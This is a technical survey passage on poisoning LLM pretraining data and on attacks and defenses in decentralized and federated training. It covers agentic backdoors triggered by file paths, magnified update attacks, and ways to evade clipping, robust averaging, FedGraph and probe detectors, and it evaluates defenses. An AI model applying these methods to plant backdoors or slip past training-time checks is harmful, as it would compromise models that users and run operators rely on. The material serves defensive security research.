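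In two further sets of experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples predicted an attack's success much better than their share of the data. In the first, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, while varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

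Poisoning 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor or every model. Gibberish is about the easiest behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behavior takes more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, so applying the result to Covenant-72B is an extrapolation. They did not put the models through realistic safety training afterwards, and in the Pythia experiments further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor.

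They also did not test the compressed, infrequent updates of a decentralized run. At Covenant-72B's settings, one poisoned document would make up about 1/7,000 of the text behind a single update, and the contributor sends only one in 64 entries of that update. The store of unsent changes might still preserve what the model learned from the document, but that would take an experiment to determine.

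### A backdoor that survives clean training

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a much more dangerous behavior in *agents*, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from an attacker's website and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time without touching the model again.

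The experiment used Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The poison came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document condition. Further training, using only clean data, then turned the models into agents in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

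The most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note describing a software change, and stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. The most effective trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help. Such paths worked equally well when they had never appeared in the poisoned data.

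With this combination, the finished 4-billion-weight agent had an attack success rate of 92.7%, averaged over three training runs. That figure counts a request as a success if any of 32 sampled responses contains the malicious command. The rate for a single response was 50.9%. These rates suggest that the backdoor worked unevenly across requests. If every request had a 50.9% chance of producing the command in each response, practically all of them would produce it at least once in 32 responses, so the roughly 7% that never did must have been much more resistant than the rest. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 cautioned in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) that the result does not mean commercial agents contain such backdoors.

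Clean training did almost nothing to remove the behavior. The success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the behavior. Poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests.

The weaker results matter as much for judging the threat. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text the agent reads, success fell to 10.5% over 32 responses and 1.8% in a single response. When the poison took the form of sample conversations instead of factual statements, even the file-path trigger reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses of the rare-string poison on the largest model. Over 32 responses, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests with 2,500 documents and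 0.8% with 50,000, which shows how noisy single training runs are. With 250 documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish attack, they got 0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger they tried.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Hu and colleagues found that success rose steeply with size, while Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference. Graf and colleagues got a third result with models they trained to favor one brand over another.

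| Study | What the poison taught | Sizes | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion weights | About the same effect |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command after a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | Success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% |
| Graf and colleagues | A preference for one brand, with no trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | About the same effect at first, but a weaker one after clean fine-tuning |

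The first two results are compatible because the experiments held different things constant. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and gave larger models more clean text, so the poison's share of the training data shrank as the models grew. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison. Their results suggest that larger models learn more from a given amount of poison or retain it better. In the 250-document study, that effect may have roughly offset the dilution.

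Hu and colleagues also ran a few tests in which the clean data grew with the model. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results come from single runs and vary too much to show a trend, so they don't confirm that larger models are more vulnerable when they also get more data.

With 0.1% poison, the brand preference shifted the models' choices by 19 percentage points at both the smallest and the largest size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Most of the shift may have disappeared because clean conversations easily overwrite a general preference but rarely affect a rule tied to a specific trigger. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. This is reasonable, but their largest model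 had 4 billion weights, and the evidence supports only the weaker claim that larger size doesn't protect a model.

### Checking sources and removing copies

The coordinator of a shared dataset can try to remove poison before anyone trains on it. As a precaution, it can publish a *hash* of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. Contributors can then confirm that they have the text the coordinator approved. Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes for image lists, and the maintainers of six datasets now publish them. Strict checking can reject much of a dataset when the files sit on other people's websites. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Files that the coordinator stores itself, like Covenant-72B's shards, don't have this problem.

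A hash check needs a trustworthy original, though, which a web crawl lacks. If a page was already poisoned when the crawler arrived, its hash will still be valid. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, or comparing successive crawls of a page to see what outsiders have added. That would help against planted comments, but much less against a page the attacker wrote and hosted, because it would look like any other new page.

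*Deduplication* removes identical or nearly identical documents, so it would catch an attacker who posted the same page hundreds of times. But adding a deduplication filter made no difference for Graf and colleagues, presumably because each comment sat on a different page. Hu and colleagues had a language model write every poisoned document on a different combination of topic and style, so they shared little except the rule they taught.

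### Looking for text that stands out

A coordinator can also search for odd-looking documents by counting unusual words or asking a language model to judge each one. This should work well on crude poison. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from nonsense strings, but about two-thirds of their planted false claims survived because a rewrite is supposed to keep a document's meaning.

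*SCOUT* (2025) reports that defenses that look for odd language fail when an attacker keeps the text coherent, for example by using a profession's normal vocabulary as the trigger. It proposes measuring how strongly each word pushes a model towards a particular answer, but it tests this on sorting text into categories and leaves models that write text for future work. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning examples that passed both a word-frequency check and a language-model judge, although the same checks stopped standard attacks.

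The coordinator can discard every flagged document, because losing 0.1% of a web crawl to false alarms hardly matters. Missed poison matters more. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who places 2,500 gibberish documents still gets 250 into the training data, enough to succeed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

### Spectral signatures

Poisoned examples that look normal to a reader may still look unusual inside a model. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), by Tran, Li and Madry, introduced a test based on this idea. The auditor trains a model on the suspect data, then records the numbers that one of its inner layers computes for each example. Call this list of numbers $h_i$ for example $i$. Within each category of the data, such as all the images labeled "dog", let $\mu$ be the average of these lists and $v$ the direction in which they vary most.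 Each example then gets a score:

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu) \cdot v\big)^2$$

If the model has learned to respond strongly to a trigger, the examples containing it should cluster far from the rest and have the highest scores. The auditor removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 per category, 250 poisoned images made a model misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After screening and retraining, the error rate on such images was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

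Those 250 images were about 5% of a category, whereas 250 documents are a tiny fraction of a web crawl. If poison makes up a share $p$ of the examples and lies a distance $d$ from the clean ones, it adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. With $p = 5\%$ and $d = 10$, it adds 4.75, which could easily make that the direction of greatest variation. If web documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset in the 250-document study held about 260 million of them, so $p$ was about one in a million and the poison would add only 0.0001. Normal differences between documents, such as recipes and legal notices, would add much more. The direction $v$ would then have nothing to do with the trigger, and the poisoned documents would get unremarkable scores.

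Poisoned data can escape detection even when it is common, if it resembles clean data closely enough. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of a detection method on sets of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned in a way that hid the trigger. The method flagged 135 images per set but in most cases caught none of the poisoned ones, even though the researchers had specified which category to search.

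The test also needs categories, which web text doesn't have, so an auditor would have to invent a grouping. It needs a trained model too, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, likewise begins by training one on the suspect dataset. This costs little for a small model, but if the original took months to train, the auditor would need a stand-in that is quicker to train and would have to hope that it had learned the same backdoor.

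### Tracing bad behavior back to its source

If someone has already seen the backdoor operate, an auditor can work backward from the behavior to the examples that caused it. *Training-data attribution* methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests one such method on models fine-tuned with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. The method identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly, while older gradient-based methods did poorly.

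That test began with a prompt that set off the backdoor, and an auditor usually doesn't have one. The dataset was also small enough to score every example. A high score doesn't guarantee that deleting the example would remove the behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples. Experiments with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) show that the scores also depend on how the auditor describes the behavior.

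For a rare trigger that the auditor knows, it may be just as good to run a plain text search of the shards and read the matches. Searching for an ordinary file path would also return many harmless documents, which attribution scores could help rank. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to use tools that search the finished model for a backdoor. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since this works whatever the trigger was.

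### Poison in one contributor's data

A coordinator cannot run any of these checks on private data. An outsider might tamper with a participant's records without the participant noticing, or the participant might be the attacker.

A contributor who poisons its own data also has more control than someone who posts pages on the web. It can repeat the same documents and choose when to use them, and nobody filters them first. In Covenant-72B, a contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so 250 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used would have made up less than 4% of one contributor's text for a round. One round would probably not have been enough. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches, perhaps because a model has to learn the behavior over many separate steps. Averaging the poisoned update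 with about 17 others would also have diluted it. But an attacker who stayed in the run could have trained on the poisoned documents every round.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) proposes that each participant screen its own records with the spectral test. This could help an honest hospital whose records someone else had altered, if enough of them were poisoned for the test to detect. But a dishonest participant can skip the test or ignore the result without the coordinator knowing.

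## Poisoned weight updates and robust averaging

A contributor can poison its own data, run the normal training program, and send the resulting update. Because the program runs on the contributor's own machine, the contributor can also change the learning rate, train for longer, or edit the weights before sending them. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) named this *model poisoning* in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and showed that it gives an attacker much more power than poisoned data alone.

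The attacker trains a model on two tasks at once. Each batch mixes ordinary examples with examples of the hidden behavior, or backdoor, such as photographs of cars with racing stripes that the attacker has labeled as birds. The ordinary examples keep the model accurate and teach it which inputs should not trigger the backdoor. The backdoor must then survive averaging with the other participants' updates. When the simulated attackers sent their updates unmodified, the honest updates canceled most of the effect and the shared model soon lost the rest.

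### Replacing the shared model in one round

In the averaging rule from the SparseLoCo example, the new shared weights are $\theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_r \Delta_r$. Suppose contributor $m$ is an attacker who wants them to equal $X$, the weights of its own backdoored model. Setting the two equal and solving for the attacker's update (and ignoring compression) gives

$$\Delta_m = \frac{R}{\alpha}(\theta - X) - \sum_{r \neq m} \Delta_r$$

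The attacker doesn't know the other contributors' updates, but late in training it hardly needs to. By then the honest contributors are pulling the weights in different directions, so their updates add up to almost nothing, and

$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{R}{\alpha}(\theta - X)$$

With 100 equal contributors and $\alpha = 1$, the attacker has to magnify its update about 100 times. If a weight is 2.00 in the shared model and 2.50 in the attacker's, the attacker's true pseudo-gradient is −0.50, so it sends −50. If the other 99 values add up to 0.30, the average is −0.497 and the new shared weight is 2.497. Without the magnification, the new weight would have been 2.002.

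Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with simulated participants on two small models, an image classifier with 2.7 million weights and a next-word predictor with 10 million. In both, a single malicious update magnified 100-fold made the backdoor work almost every time without reducing the model's normal accuracy. The backdoors faded as honest training continued, but even one of the weaker ones in the word predictor still worked more than 20 rounds later. They seemed to last longest when honest participants had little data resembling the trigger, because those participants' updates were then less likely to overwrite them.

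Attackers who controlled several participants could repeat the attack. Among roughly 80,000 simulated users of the word predictor, eight malicious users were enough to reach 50% average accuracy on the backdoor. An attack that only poisoned data needed many more. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another.

Magnification may work less well on large language models. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models of about seven billion weights with ten simulated contributors. When the malicious contributors doubled their updates, the shared model broke down and repeated the same word over and over. One possible reason is that the derivation assumes honest updates roughly cancel out, which may never happen in a short fine-tuning run. So the 100-fold attack is well supported for small models near the end of training, but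 it may not carry over to every run.

### What a size limit changes

A coordinator can block this attack by limiting the size of updates. The size, or *norm*, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written $\lVert \Delta_r \rVert$. *Norm clipping* shrinks any update longer than a limit $S$ and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta_r \leftarrow \Delta_r \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_r \rVert}\right)$$

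Suppose there are 100 contributors, honest updates have norm 1, the clipping limit is also 1, and the attacker's model is 0.5 away from the shared one. To replace the shared model in one round, the attacker would need to send an update of norm 50. Clipping reduces this update to norm 1, so it moves the shared model by only 0.01, a fiftieth of the way to the attacker's model.

But the attacker can try again in the next round. If honest training undoes none of the change, the attacker needs 50 rounds to cover the whole distance, or 10 rounds with five accounts. Fewer contributors make this faster. Covenant-72B, which also rescaled submissions by size, averaged about 17 updates per round, so an attacker there would need only about nine rounds out of more than 6,000. Real attacks should be slower because some honest updates will work against the backdoor. But the attacker may not have to cover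 the whole distance, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a smaller magnification still gave good accuracy on the backdoor.

The coordinator cannot solve this by lowering the limit $S$. Once $S$ is smaller than honest updates, the limit shrinks honest and malicious updates alike, which slows training and leaves the attacker with the same share of the average.

A coordinator could also reject updates that look unusual in some other way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated this defense by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss for anything the coordinator's detector would flag, so that training favors weights that contain the backdoor and also pass the check. The attacker has to know how the detector works, which is a safe assumption when the run's code is public.

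### Averages that ignore extreme values

Another option is to replace the average with a rule that gives extreme values little or no influence. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the values that contributors sent for each weight and takes the middle one. The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues analyzed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

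*Krum*, from *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard and colleagues, 2017), compares whole updates instead of single weights. The coordinator first decides how many attackers, $f$, it wants to withstand. It then gives each update a score, which is the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbors:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $R - f - 2$ other updates closest to update $i$. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

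Suppose four honest contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one weight. Their average is 1.05. A fifth contributor, the attacker, first sends 10 and then 1.15, which is inside the honest range. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end, Krum is configured for one attacker, and the clipping limit is 1.5.

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 10 | Result if the attacker sends 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
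| Plain mean | 2.84 | 1.07 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Krum | 1.00 or 1.10 (a tie) | 1.15 |
| Mean after clipping | 1.14 | 1.07 |

Against the crude attack, all four defenses give a result close to the honest average. When the attacker submits 1.15 instead, the defenses have nothing to remove. The median and the trimmed mean still end up slightly above the honest average, and Krum selects the attacker's value because it has the closest neighbors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also report that Krum made their attack stronger. Since Krum uses a single update, an attacker whose update is selected determines the whole model without having to magnify that update.

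A difference of 0.05 or 0.10 in one weight is probably harmless in a single round, but the attacker can choose a value for every weight in the model and push in the same direction every round. Honest deviations are partly random and tend to cancel over time. None of these rules accounts for this, because each evaluates every round separately.

The median also works poorly with Covenant-72B's compression, which kept one in 64 entries of each update and set the rest to zero. If contributors chose their entries independently, each weight would receive an average of 17/64, or about 0.27, non-zero values per round. The median would be zero almost everywhere, and the model would hardly learn. Honest contributors' choices probably overlap more than this, but rarely enough for a majority to choose the same entry. A coordinator could take the median of only the non-zero values, but there would often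 be just one or two, too few to tell which is unusual.

### When honest contributors disagree

Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it might send anything, whether through malice or a fault. Researchers in Byzantine-robust learning study rules such as Krum and the median, and have proved that training can still approach a good model when some participants are Byzantine. The early proofs assume that most participants are honest and that their data is similar. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that federated data is usually not similar, and that the proofs concern only convergence, meaning whether training settles on a model with low loss. Since a backdoor barely changes the loss, an attack can succeed without contradicting the proofs.

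When honest contributors have different data, no averaging rule can guarantee the right average. Suppose nine of ten hospitals send 1.0 for a weight and the other sends 2.0. The right average is 1.1 if that hospital is a children's hospital with unusual patients, but 1.0 if it is an attacker. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. In general, when a share $p$ of contributors sends values at a distance $d$ from the rest, the error in the worse case is at least $pd/2$. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a related limit for training itself, where the unavoidable error grows with the share of attackers and with how much honest contributors differ.

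Rules that remove outliers can also harm the model when nobody is attacking it. If four of ten hospitals treat a rare disease, their updates might raise a weight that the other six leave unchanged. The median update to that weight is zero, so the shared model learns nothing from those patients, who may be the reason the other hospitals joined. Bagdasaryan and colleagues cite evidence that medians greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differs. These rules are also incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the updates.

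Attackers can exploit disagreement among honest contributors even when everyone draws on similar data. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg describe attackers who estimate the average and spread of the honest values for each weight, then all send the same value a small distance from the average. Some honest values will be further from the average on that side by chance, so a robust rule will treat the attackers' values as more typical than those honest ones.

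For example, suppose 10 of 50 contributors are attackers who want to raise a weight. If they all submit a value that 16 of the 40 honest values exceed, they hold the middle positions and their value becomes the median. When honest values follow a bell curve, 40% of them lie more than a quarter of a standard deviation above the average, so the attackers can shift the median by about 0.25 standard deviations in every round. That is close to the median's normal random error, which would be roughly 0.2 standard deviations for 40 honest contributors. But random errors partly cancel, so after 100 rounds they would typically add up to about 2 standard deviations, while the attackers' shifts would add up to 25 if honest training did not counteract them. Baruch and colleagues used the method both to ruin image models and to insert backdoors in them.

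Similar problems appear in language models. Chen and colleagues tested RFA, a method related to the median that gives less weight to distant updates, on a LLaMA2 model with four malicious contributors out of ten. Across five types of trigger, attacks succeeded 47% to 91% of the time with RFA and 44% to 92% with plain averaging.

They also tested FLAME, which groups updates by direction, keeps the largest group, clips its updates to the median size and adds random noise. It caught fewer than 20% of the malicious updates and rejected about half of the honest ones. At those rates, the attackers' share of the average would rise from 40% to just over half. Stronger random noise stopped all five attacks completely, but the model then wrote nonsense.

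### How many attackers should a run expect?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage argue that many published attacks on federated learning assume unrealistic shares of malicious contributors. To control 20% of the users of a keyboard app with a billion users, an attacker would need 200 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% or less more realistic for such services, and find that simple defenses work well at that level.

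Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attempts to ruin a model, which must greatly affect its general performance to succeed. Backdoors may require fewer attackers. The eight participants who attacked the word predictor made up 0.01% of its users, though they succeeded with no limit on the size of their updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument is therefore strong when applied to sabotage of a large phone network, but weaker when applied to backdoors.

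It works much less well for permissionless runs, which have far fewer contributors. In Covenant-72B, a single contributor supplied about 6% of an average round, about 60 times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Four would have supplied about 24%, more than the 20% in the 10-out-of-50 example. An attacker could register four accounts without anyone's approval, and the main obstacle would be the price of four eight-chip servers, which would deter a hobbyist but not a company or a government.

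A federation of ten hospitals also has few members, so one malicious member makes up 10% of it. But the hospitals know one another and have signed contracts, so an attacker would probably have to break into a member's systems or recruit someone on its staff. The realistic number of attackers therefore depends on both how many contributors a project has and how it admits them. The operators of a whitelisted run of 20 known organizations may reasonably plan for one attacker, but those of a permissionless run of the same size have no comparable basis for ruling out five or ten.

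### One attacker and two checks

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang et al., ICLR 2026) suggests that a single attacker can be enough to make a model trained jointly across distant sites answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The experiment tested the attack on three language models that already had safety training.

The defenses tested what each submitted model could do. One check measured performance on ordinary tasks and rejected updates that reduced it. The other tested whether the model gave harmful answers to harmful questions. Both worked against a simple attack that trained the model to comply with every request.

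Tang and colleagues then hid the harmful behavior behind a trigger. They mixed the attacker's training data with examples of proper refusals, so the model behaved safely whenever the trigger was absent. They also penalized large changes during the harmful training, which preserved performance on ordinary tasks. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, and the checks detected it only 7% of the time. The second check could hardly have done better without knowing the trigger, because a clean model would have refused its questions in the same way.

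The percentages differ between accounts of the work. In an earlier workshop version, Tang and colleagues reported success above 70% and detection below 5% with "a few attackers". A blog post about their finished paper gives a success rate of 74% to 93% on LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models. It also lists the training scheme of INTELLECT-1, the whitelisted 10-billion-weight run, among the settings the attack applies to. All of these results come from simulations, and nobody attacked the real INTELLECT-1 run.

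How well the results apply to other runs depends on the number of honest participants. One attacker among five participants has 20 times as much weight in the average as one among 100, so applying the 80% figure to a larger run would require a new test.

A detection rate of 7% could also be enough to catch an attacker who submits many updates. If each submission had an independent 7% chance of being caught, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 97% chance of being caught at least once, and the coordinator could then exclude the account permanently. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who sends similar updates every round will probably keep passing the same check for the same reason. An excluded attacker could also rejoin a permissionless run under another name.

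### FedGraph: updates that agree too closely

FedGraph, a defense by Chen and colleagues, looks for updates that are unusually similar, whereas most defenses look for an update that differs from the others. Attackers who share a goal should send similar updates, while honest contributors with different data should send varied ones. Contributors in the experiments trained *LoRA* weights, a small set of added numbers that adjusts a model while its original weights stay fixed.

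FedGraph compares the direction of each pair of updates using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It links two contributors if their similarity is above 0.8. Each contributor then gets three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network. A clustering program looks for a group with similar numbers that includes more than half of all contributors, and the coordinator ignores anyone outside it. This assumes that most contributors are honest.

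According to the paper's summary, FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%, detects 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly rejects 2.33% of honest ones. Both detection figures come from one test, in which a trigger made a LLaMA2 model respond with insults. Four of the ten contributors were malicious, each with half of its data poisoned. On the same model, attack success still reached 21% in one test where the trigger unlocked harmful answers and 18% in another where it made the model refuse harmless requests.

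In all the tests where the attack aimed to make the model misjudge the mood of a sentence, it succeeded 29% to 50% of the time. These rates overstate the attack's effect, because the model could answer only "positive" or "negative" and gave the attacker's preferred answer 30% to 50% of the time even without the trigger.

FedGraph did less well against smaller groups of attackers. The table averages Chen and colleagues' results for the five types of trigger.

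| Malicious contributors out of ten | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected | Attack success with a plain average | Attack success with FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 85% | 7% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 6% | 38% | 7% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 68% | 0% |

With three attackers, FedGraph failed against a trigger based on the date, which isn't apparent from its average result. It caught only 17% of the malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

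The detection rate in the first row is low because a lone attacker has no partner to resemble. Chen and colleagues reply that a lone attacker achieves little anyway. They say that attackers who reduce their numbers or use less poison become harder to detect but also less effective. Their results support this for the attacks they tried. But one of the five triggers still worked 37% of the time with a single attacker and a plain average, and Tang and colleagues' lone attacker reached 80% with a more careful method. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but together they make it risky to assume that lone attackers are weak.

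Chen and colleagues considered attackers who adapt to FedGraph, but only by using fewer accounts, less poison or more magnification. They did not test attackers who make their updates differ from one another, which is the obvious way to evade a detector that looks for similarity. It may not take much. Suppose each malicious update combines a shared part of length 1 with a private random part of length $q$, and the random parts are unrelated to one another. The similarity between two such updates is

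$$\frac{1}{1 + q^2}$$

This falls below 0.8 once $q$ exceeds 0.5. The attackers would lose their links to one another, and averaging would partly cancel the random parts while keeping the shared part.

Whether this would evade FedGraph depends on whether the honest updates are linked. In one case that Chen and colleagues show, the honest updates had no links, so attackers without links would have blended in. In a second case, all the honest updates were linked, so attackers without links would have stood out. To blend in, they would also have needed to imitate the honest updates. The second case is probably closer to a run like Covenant-72B, where everyone trains on similar text. Close agreement between contributors would be normal there, so FedGraph's main warning sign would be less informative.

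The test models' poor performance is another reason for caution. FedGraph's model had a perplexity of 353 on its main task, compared with more than 100,000 for the plain average and the two rival defenses. FedGraph did best by far, but 353 is still very poor for a language model of this size. A defense can look more effective than it is if the model is too damaged to learn the backdoor properly.

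### Safe-FedLLM: a classifier for malicious updates

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a *probe*, a simple classifier, to recognize malicious updates. Before the shared training begins, the coordinator simulates honest and malicious contributors, collects their LoRA updates and trains the probe on them. The probe uses only the changes to the model's first layer. It multiplies each number in those changes by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the update is malicious. During the shared training, contributors whose updates look malicious count less in the average.

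The malicious contributors in this study trained the model on harmful answers, with no trigger. This reduces safety for every user and should be easier to notice than a backdoor. Ten simulated contributors had 500 examples each, and the coordinator picked three of them at random in each of 100 rounds. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the finished model handled safely in one of the four data combinations, as judged by matching phrases in its answers. Three of the ten contributors were malicious in every row except the first.

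| Averaging method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no malicious contributors | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| Plain average | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Probe on the submitted update | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| Probe on a separate "shadow" update | 91.9% | 97.9% |

The trimmed mean did no better than the plain average, but it was unlikely to in this experiment. When the coordinator picks three out of ten contributors and three of the ten are malicious, at least two of the three picked will be malicious in 18% of rounds. No rule that trusts the majority can work in those rounds. Krum's original guarantee requires more than $2f + 2$ participants to withstand $f$ attackers, so it needs at least five for one attacker, and these rounds had three. The poor results are fair evidence about small rounds, but little evidence about how these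 rules would do with 20 or more contributors.

The last row looks like an almost complete recovery, and the shadow version also identified malicious contributors almost perfectly, but this method depends on those contributors cooperating. Each contributor trains a second set of LoRA weights, called the shadow, along with the real set. The coordinator runs the probe on the shadow but adds the real update to the shared model. A dishonest contributor could therefore train the shadow on harmless text and the real weights on harmful text. The simulated attackers never tried this, so the result shows only that the probe can separate honest from harmful training when everyone reports truthfully.

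The version that examines the submitted update is more relevant to a run with untrusted contributors, because that is the update that enters the model. It did well on Llama. On Qwen, it scored below Multi-Krum and several other existing defenses in the data combination shown, but in the other three combinations it scored between 83% and 97% and beat all of those defenses.

In this version, the coordinator scores contributors during the first 20 rounds and keeps those scores for the remaining 80, because updates change as training progresses and the probe becomes less accurate. An attacker could behave honestly for 20 rounds, earn a good score and then start sending poisoned updates. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the drift. They also acknowledge that the probe may need retraining for each new model and that it requires contributors to start from the same random LoRA weights.

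They did not test any attacker who tried to fool the probe. They trained the probe on the same collections of harmful examples that the simulated attackers used, though not on the same individual examples, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of poison is uncertain. An attacker who knew the design could add the probe's score to the training loss, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with other detectors in 2018. The attacker could also train the first layer honestly and confine the harmful changes to later layers, which the probe does not examine. That might weaken the attack, but a training run in this study took less than three hours, so someone could test it quickly.

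## How an open run scores and selects its contributors

Covenant-72B's validator used Gauntlet, a system that estimates how much each update improves the model, ranks the contributors and passes the best updates on for averaging. The validator did not check updates for signs of malice. Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet for runs in which contributors may change the training program, so the validator has no single correct update to compare each submission with.

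### From upload to average

Every round ends with a short upload period, and the validator ignores any pseudo-gradient that arrives early or late.

The validator then quickly checks a large group of contributors, confirming that each upload exists, arrived on time and has the right format. It also checks whether the contributor's copy of the model has drifted from the shared one, using two numbers that the contributor sends from every block of weights. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, averaging moved each weight up or down by exactly $\alpha$ per round. Dividing the average difference from the validator's copy by $\alpha$ therefore gives a rough count of missed rounds, and the limit was 3. Each time a contributor fails a quick check, the validator multiplies part of its score, $\mu$, by 0.75, so three failures in a row cut $\mu$ to 42% of its previous value.

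The main test is slower, so the validator applies it to only a few contributors, chosen at random. It measures the model's loss $L$ on some text $D$, applies one contributor's update, and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}_r(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_r, D)$$

A positive score means the update helped. The test step $\beta$ is smaller than the real step $\alpha$ because one contributor's update is noisier than an average of many.

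The validator computes this score twice, once on text it assigned to the contributor and once on other text. Training on a passage usually lowers the loss on that passage more than on others, so a contributor who did the assigned work should score higher on the assigned text. Suppose A is honest, B copies A's update, and C sends random numbers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unassigned text, before and after | 2.500, 2.490 | 2.500, 2.490 | 2.500, 2.503 |
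| Loss score on unassigned text | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.003 |
| Loss on assigned text, before and after | 2.520, 2.505 | 2.480, 2.471 | 2.510, 2.512 |
| Loss score on assigned text | 0.015 | 0.009 | −0.002 |
| Higher on assigned text? | Yes | No | Yes, by luck |

The validator records +1 when a contributor passes a comparison and −1 when it fails, and $\mu$ is a running average of these results. If a contributor passes a share $q$ of its comparisons, $\mu$ settles around $2q - 1$. An honest contributor who passes 90% of the time ends up near 0.8. B and C pass about half the time, so they end up near zero.

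Raw loss scores vary too much between rounds to compare directly, so the validator ranks the contributors it has just tested by their scores on unassigned text. It enters this ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A contributor's final score is its OpenSkill rating times $\mu$. B ranks level with A but has a $\mu$ near zero, so B earns little by copying. C does badly on both the rating and $\mu$.

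The 1.2-billion-weight run averaged the updates from the 15 contributors with the highest final scores, giving each equal weight. It first divided each update by its own norm, whereas Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to the median norm. If three updates have norms of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and an attacker's has a norm of 30, the median is 1.1 but the mean is 8.25, so using the mean would allow the attacker a much larger update.

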